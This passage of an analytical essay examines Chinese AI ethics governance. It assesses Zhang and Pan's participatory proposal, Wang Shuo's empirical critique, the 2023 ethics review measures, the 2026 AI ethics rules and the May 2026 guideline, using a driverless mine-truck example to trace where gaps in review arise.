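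These cases suggest that participation works best on local or technical questions and when the authorities have not made up their minds. It might therefore lead to changes to the district's cameras, but almost certainly not to a national policy that the leadership connects with security. Experts and companies also have an advantage, because they know how to comment on a draft. In Fung's terms, participants would usually have the power to advise, and would have more power only if an official chose to give it to them.

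Advice is more useful when people can criticise in public. Liu Lu 刘露, Yang Xiaolei 杨晓雷 and Gao Wen 高文 (2021) recognised this in *我国人工智能伦理监管需求分析及对策研究*, which calls for relatively ample room for public speech so that all stakeholders can discuss AI safety. Censorship narrows that room, and it is hard to see how Habermas's standard could be met on a subject people cannot discuss freely.

Participation may also be only for show. Yang Jin 杨进 and Du Yanyong 杜严勇 have analysed "ethics washing" in AI, which they divide into hypocrisy of motive and falseness of result, according to the editor's note printed with Xia Yonghong 夏永红's *人工智能伦理治理范式*. A hearing about the cameras held after the district had signed the contract would be an example. Ding proposes that the government and companies answer public criticism with corrections that others can verify. A duty of this kind would make Zhang and Pan's proposal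 considerably stronger. The district, for instance, could publish each main objection, its reply and any resulting changes.

### Wang Shuo's criticism and a possible reply

Zhang and Pan mainly argue for participatory norms rather than test them. Their abstract presents greater efficiency and fairness as results of the framework without mentioning a survey, case study or trial. That is normal for a proposal, but whether participation makes governance more efficient is a factual question that needs evidence.

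Wang Shuo thinks the whole field has this weakness and has produced few concrete measures, because Chinese research on the subject grew out of philosophy and focuses on abstract principles. By 2024, Chinese core journals had published 7,103 papers on the ethics of science and technology and related subjects, with more than 590 a year from 2019 onwards. Organisations around the world issued over 200 sets of AI ethics guidelines and recommendations between 2016 and 2022. Wang Shuo's article does not discuss Zhang and Pan, but their advice to legislate, educate and cooperate is open to the same criticism.

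Wang Shuo recommends four empirical methods:

- Questionnaires can show how attitudes differ between social groups. A Tsinghua centre surveyed 5,000 people in 2024 for a study of students' literacy in science and technology ethics.
- Case studies, including interviews and observation, can pick up value judgements that statistics miss. Research on food-delivery riders, for example, has revealed how algorithms control their work.
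- Large-scale analysis of social media can follow public opinion as an event unfolds.
- Experiments and simulations can place people, or AI agents standing in for them, in a specific ethical situation.

All four would help with the cameras. Interviews might show that pupils are more afraid of classmates seeing the scores than of the school keeping them, which a committee of adults could easily miss.

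Zhang and Pan could reply that evidence about what people think does not settle what the rule should be. In one of Wang Shuo's own examples, an analysis of online discussion of the gene-edited babies found that part of the public thought it more important for China to get ahead in the technology than to follow international ethics. Policymakers should know this, but it is hardly a reason to permit such experiments. In a participatory process, people who hold that view would have to defend it to patients, parents and scientists, and might change their minds. Simulated participants have a similar limitation, since a simulated parent can help predict an objection but cannot consent to anything.

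They could also point out that a sandbox and an adjustable assessment system are ways of gathering evidence. This is a good reply, but they would then have to test participation as well as the rules it produces. A district could have experts write the camera rules for half of its schools, and have pupils, parents and teachers help write them for the other half. After a year it could compare how long each process took, how many complaints followed and whether the schools kept to the rules. If the participatory schools did no better, the claim about efficiency would be in doubt, although Habermas's reason for including the pupils would still apply.

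## How ethics review works and how it has been extended to AI

In China, institutions' own ethics review committees are mainly responsible for applying ethical rules to particular projects. The Ministry of Science and Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023) set out how these committees work. The co-issuers included the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the military's science and technology committee. The measures took effect in December 2023 and turn the general demands of the 2022 Opinions into a procedure with votes and deadlines. Separate rules for AI followed in 2026 and reuse most of that procedure.

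### Which projects need review, and who reviews them

Any project that involves laboratory animals or human participants needs review, and the latter includes surveys and work with personal data. Other projects need review if they may pose ethical risks to life and health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. The 2022 Opinions left unclear whether a company training a model without human subjects needed its committee's approval. Since December 2023, it has needed approval if the model may pose any of these risks.

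Institutions working in the life sciences, medicine, AI and similar fields must set up a committee if their research touches "sensitive" areas of ethics, but the measures do not define "sensitive". Other institutions may set one up if they need one. Institutions without a competent committee and researchers without an employer must commission an outside committee in writing to do the review.

A committee has at least seven members, who serve for up to five years and can be reappointed. They must include specialists in the relevant science, experts in fields such as ethics and law, both men and women, and people from outside the institution. The measures set no minimum number of outsiders and do not specify who appoints the members. A meeting needs only five members, and approval requires the votes of two-thirds of those present, so four employees can outvote a single outsider.

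### From application to decision

The researchers first assess the ethical risks of their own project, using a method their committee has drawn up. If the project falls within the scope of the measures, its leader applies for review. The application describes the plan, the risks, and how the researchers will control those risks and respond to an emergency. It also covers funding, conflicts of interest, consent forms, and the sources of any data, samples or animals, and includes a written promise to follow the rules.

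The committee ordinarily meets to consider whether a project has scientific and social value and whether its risks are reasonable given its benefits. If the project involves algorithms, members also check for fairness, transparency, reliability and controllability, and for adequate protection of users. They generally have 30 days to approve the project, approve it with changes, ask for changes and review it again, or reject it. Applicants who disagree with the decision can appeal only to the same committee.

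As few as two committee members can review a project under a simplified procedure if its risks are no greater than those of daily life or a health check-up. The procedure also covers minor changes to an approved plan and routine follow-up. If the reviewers disagree, have doubts or want to refuse, the case goes to a full meeting. In emergencies such as epidemics, committees generally have 72 hours to complete a review, and the measures forbid lowering standards because of the emergency.

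After approving a project, the committee reviews it again, usually at least once a year, and can suspend or stop it. The project leader must report changes that may affect the risks. Institutions register their committees on a national platform within 30 days of setting them up and file a report every March. The platform supports the regulators, and the measures do not provide for public access to it.

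Violations include skipping review, going beyond the approved scope, falsifying documents and obstructing a committee. The measures set no fines, so authorities punish offenders under existing laws. Anyone may complain to the institution or to the authorities, so an engineer who finds harm in her company's product can report a breach outside the company. The 2022 Opinions did not provide this option. She still has no specific protection from retaliation.

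### Expert re-review

The 2023 Review Measures list seven kinds of project that need expert re-review. Four of them concern the life sciences and medicine, such as research that alters the genes of human embryos and clinical studies of invasive brain-computer interfaces. The other three concern AI:

- systems that merge people and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, psychological or emotional state, or health;
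- algorithmic models, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion or guide social consciousness;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with safety or health risks.

The provincial authority or the ministry in charge of the industry assembles a panel of at least five experts, including specialists in ethics and law. Members of the original committee may not take part. The panel has about 30 days to agree or disagree, and agreement requires two-thirds of all its members. The committee then makes the final decision based on the panel's opinion. Approved projects go on the national platform, and follow-up reviews take place at least every six months in most cases.

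The panel mainly judges whether the committee's opinion was lawful and reasonable. It may ask the researchers for an explanation, but it does not have to re-examine the project, so it could also miss a risk that the committee overlooked. The panel must also take China's technological needs into account, which presumably makes it harder to refuse a project that the government considers strategically important.

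### The 2026 rules for AI

The official Chinese text of the 2026 AI ethics measures is dated 20 March 2026, and the measures took effect that day. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced them two weeks later, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). Nine other bodies signed them. SESEC, a European standards project in China, lists these in *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026) as the planning commission, the central bank, the internet regulator, the ministries of education, science and agriculture, the health commission, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the national association for science and technology.

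The measures apply to AI research, development and similar activities within mainland China that may pose ethical risks. They add human dignity to the areas of risk named in 2023. Applicants have to describe how their algorithms work, where the data comes from, how they will test the system, and who is likely to use it. Reviewers then concentrate on six areas:

- **Human wellbeing:** whether the project has scientific and social value, and whether its benefits justify its risks.
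- **Fairness:** how the developers chose the training data, and what they do to prevent bias, discrimination and "algorithmic exploitation" (算法压榨), a term associated with platforms that squeeze delivery riders and drivers.
- **Control and reliability:** whether the system copes with extreme conditions, whether users can intervene, and whether there are plans for monitoring and emergencies.
- **Transparency:** whether the developers disclose the system's purpose, logic and risks, and try to make it explainable.
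- **Traceable responsibility:** whether logs record each stage, and whether the staff are qualified.
- **Privacy:** whether personal data has effective protection throughout.

The largest change from 2023 is the attention to services. The measures provide for risk monitoring, testing, certification and advice for companies, with extra support for small firms, and encourage sharing datasets and auditing tools for ethics review. Provincial authorities and ministries can set up service centres that review projects for institutions unable to do so themselves. The industry ministry says the measures emphasise services because AI companies lack technical means, complete standards and governance tools.

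The smaller changes mostly concern procedure. An applicant now has three working days to appeal and gets a new decision within seven if the grounds are sufficient. In an emergency, the review that precedes expert re-review should take no more than 36 hours. The rules no longer list approval subject to changes as a decision, although the Chinese wording allows for decisions that aren't listed. The unofficial translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) obscures this change by giving "approval after modification" where the Chinese has a second review after modification. The 2023 Review Measures still apply to anything the AI rules don't cover.

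Expert re-review still covers the same three types of AI system, but the exemption is broader in practice. A project may skip re-review if it already goes through registration, filing or approval under the rules for fields such as deep synthesis (which includes deepfakes), recommendation algorithms and generative AI, provided those procedures include ethical requirements. The 2023 text had a similar exemption but did not name any fields. The ministry presents this as relief for companies. The exemption could remove much of the second category from re-review, because Chinese rules already require providers to file recommendation algorithms that can mobilise the public. The 2026 measures do not require companies to submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm, although Geopolitechs reports that companies must do so.

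The final text is stricter in some respects and looser in others than the August 2025 draft, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2025). The draft required committees only of institutions with the necessary means, whereas the final text refers back to the stricter 2023 rule. The final text also bars a service centre from both reviewing and re-reviewing the same project. However, the draft called for applicants to assess misuse and abuse as well as intended use, while the final text covers only the expected application. The final text still calls for logs, but it drops the draft's stipulation that they be good enough to identify who was responsible when something went wrong.

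### The guideline of May 2026

English-language reports called the measures a "guideline", so they are easy to confuse with the Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0, a separate document released on 19 May 2026 (Jiang and Shi, 2026, *Guideline calls for human-centric AI*). The national technical committee on cybersecurity standards issued that document, and the drafters included Tsinghua, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek. Tsinghua's role does not mean that Zhang took part.

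The guideline sets out principles for reference and creates no new approval step. It applies more widely than the review measures because it addresses users of AI as well as developers and service providers. Under the guideline, users should avoid excessive dependence on AI and not let it replace real relationships. Providers should keep human judgement and the ability to intervene at key stages, and guard against recommendations that narrow or mislead people's thinking. Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, pointed out that the guideline also covers AI's consumption of energy and resources.

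Earlier that month the industry ministry had launched a pilot programme for AI ethics review and services. It starts in provinces that already host national pilot zones for AI, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026).

### A driverless truck goes through review

Suppose a private company is developing software for driverless trucks in an open-pit mine where people also work on foot. The software controls when the trucks brake. The project leader should assess the risks and apply to the company's ethics committee for review. If she treats the software as ordinary engineering and does not apply, she breaks the rules, but the committee may never find out.

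If she does apply, the committee should ask whether the trucks can cope with dust on a camera, whether a worker can stop them, and whether the logs record enough to explain a collision. It must also decide whether the project is on the list for expert re-review. This is probably where the company could most easily avoid re-review, because the measures do not define "highly autonomous". It could employ one person to watch twenty trucks on a screen and argue that a human is in charge. The committee members judging that argument would be colleagues who know that re-review may take another month.

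If the committee puts the project on the list, the provincial authority convenes a panel. The exemption for generative AI and similar fields would not obviously apply, but the 2023 exemption might apply if another regulator's approval already covered ethics. In that case, the workers' protection would depend on how seriously that regulator took ethics.

An approved project is registered and has a follow-up review within about six months, but the company might update the software every week in the meantime. If the project leader calls an update minor, two committee members can approve it. If she thinks it doesn't affect the risks, she might not report it.

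The last gap appears after the company sells the system. A mine manager might then raise the trucks' speed limit or send home the person at the screen. The 2026 measures apply to research, development and "other" activities, which do not clearly include using a product. Under the 2025 draft, the company would at least have had to consider such misuse in its application. Ordinary workplace safety law would still apply to the mine.

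### What is known about practice

No national count of committees, reviews or refusals appears to be public, even though the registration platform should make one easy to produce. The available evidence comes mostly from people who work on research ethics. Zhou, Sun and Zhou (2024), in *Interpretation and implementation reflection on the Measures for Scientific and Technological Ethics*, report that committees often stamped grant applications without examining them because deadlines were tight. Some projects still received no real review after winning funding. Most institutes and companies in AI and other emerging fields had no committee, and some that knew they needed one deliberately avoided setting one up.

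This expert assessment gave no figures and was written only months after the 2023 Review Measures took effect, so it is of little use for judging how many AI companies have committees now. At least one large company, Alibaba, has one. Zhou Jingren, a senior AI executive there, told China Daily that the company had set up an ethics committee for large language models from the outset and invited outside experts.

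Zhou and colleagues also thought it unrealistic to rely on researchers and institutions to report listed projects, since they may evade review or miss the deadline. They expected panels in different places to apply different standards. Several provinces had begun recruiting experts, and Sichuan's science department was asking institutions to nominate people with senior posts or doctorates, good records and knowledge of ethics. Recruiting experts should improve the panels, but it does not address projects that go unreported.

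The doubt about committees judging their own employer is harder to settle with evidence. Hospitals have long used internal committees, and the rules require members to declare conflicts of interest and stand aside where necessary. But a member with no personal stake in a colleague's project still depends on the company for a salary, and may know that the product has to launch before the end of the year. Publishing anonymised decisions would help outsiders see whether a committee ever rejects a project. A fixed share of outside members would probably help more. The 2026 measures may slightly weaken the position of outside members, because their rule on who must attend a meeting refers to professional backgrounds but does not separately mention people from other institutions.

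### Ma Jie on fixed procedures

Ma Jie 马洁 (2026), who teaches ethics in Suzhou, argues more generally in *Research on Adaptive Mechanisms of Ethical Review of Science and Technology* that review frameworks built for biomedical research are too static for technologies such as AI. Ma says reviewers reduce principles to a checklist and balance them mechanically when they conflict. They also tend to judge a project only once. Ma gives the example of a company that has no further duties after it removes names from a dataset, although someone may later identify the people by combining the dataset with other data.

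Ma's alternative draws on reflective equilibrium, John Rawls's method of adjusting principles and considered judgements in light of each other until they fit. Norman Daniels added background theories to the method, and Ma includes scientific knowledge among them. A committee would begin with agreed principles, collect evidence on how the technology performs and how people respond to it, and then revise the principles or the technology. A new round would start automatically when an indicator crossed a set threshold. Public attitudes would count as evidence alongside expert opinion.

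The charge of one-off judgement is too strong as a description of the Chinese rules, since both sets of measures require follow-up reviews and reassessment when risks change. But in follow-up, reviewers mostly check the project against its plan and known risks, and do not consider whether the criteria still make sense. The re-review list is better evidence for Ma's point, because regulators are supposed to adjust it as needed, yet the three AI items of 2026 repeat those of 2023 word for word. In May 2026 Fan Kefeng, whose institute helped draft the new guideline, described AI applications as increasingly autonomous with the arrival of agents. The list mentions autonomy only in settings with safety or health risks, so it might not cover an agent that negotiates contracts or dismisses staff.

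Flexible principles are risky because a committee inside a company could revise them whenever they became inconvenient. Ma would keep dignity, informed consent and privacy as fixed limits and require written reasons for each decision. This is reasonable, but someone outside the company would have to check the reasons. It also seems unlikely that a committee could consult the public and several disciplines within 30 days, as Ma's method would require.

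### How the rules compare with Zhang and Pan's recommendations

Ma wants continuing review with public involvement, which is close to what Zhang and Pan (2024) had proposed for AI in *Participatory ethical regulations*. The rules match some of their recommendations better than others.

| Recommendation | What the 2023 and 2026 rules contain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Affected groups help to make the rules | Public comment on the 2025 draft; no reserved committee seats for users or the public | Partly adopted |
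| Legislation | Trial measures from ministries, enforced through existing laws | Partly adopted |
| Assessment that adjusts over time | Follow-up reviews and an adjustable list, but fixed criteria | Partly adopted |
| Education and training | Training for researchers and committee members; support for courses and careers | Adopted |
| International cooperation | Exchanges and shared standards; review in each partner's country for joint projects | Adopted |
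| Sandbox trials of regulations | No provision | Absent |

"Partly adopted" overstates how far the 2026 measures provide for public participation, since they only encourage it, in an article on publicity and education meant to improve the public's ethical awareness. The mine workers could complain about the trucks, but nobody would have to consult them before approving the software. The pilot programme of May 2026 is the closest thing to a sandbox, but it tests ways of organising review in selected provinces, while the sandbox Zhang and Pan want would compare different rules.

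None of this shows that Zhang influenced the government. The article appeared in November 2024, more than a year after the 2023 Review Measures, so only the 2026 rules could reflect it. The recommendations the government adopted most fully, on education and international cooperation, were also the most common in the field, and the 2022 Opinions already contained both.

Zhang does not appear to have commented publicly on either set of measures. The closest he has come is citing, with Pan, the San Francisco case in which a university board blocked a study that local residents had helped to plan. Under the Chinese rules, the researchers could have appealed to the committee that refused them, but the residents could not have appealed.
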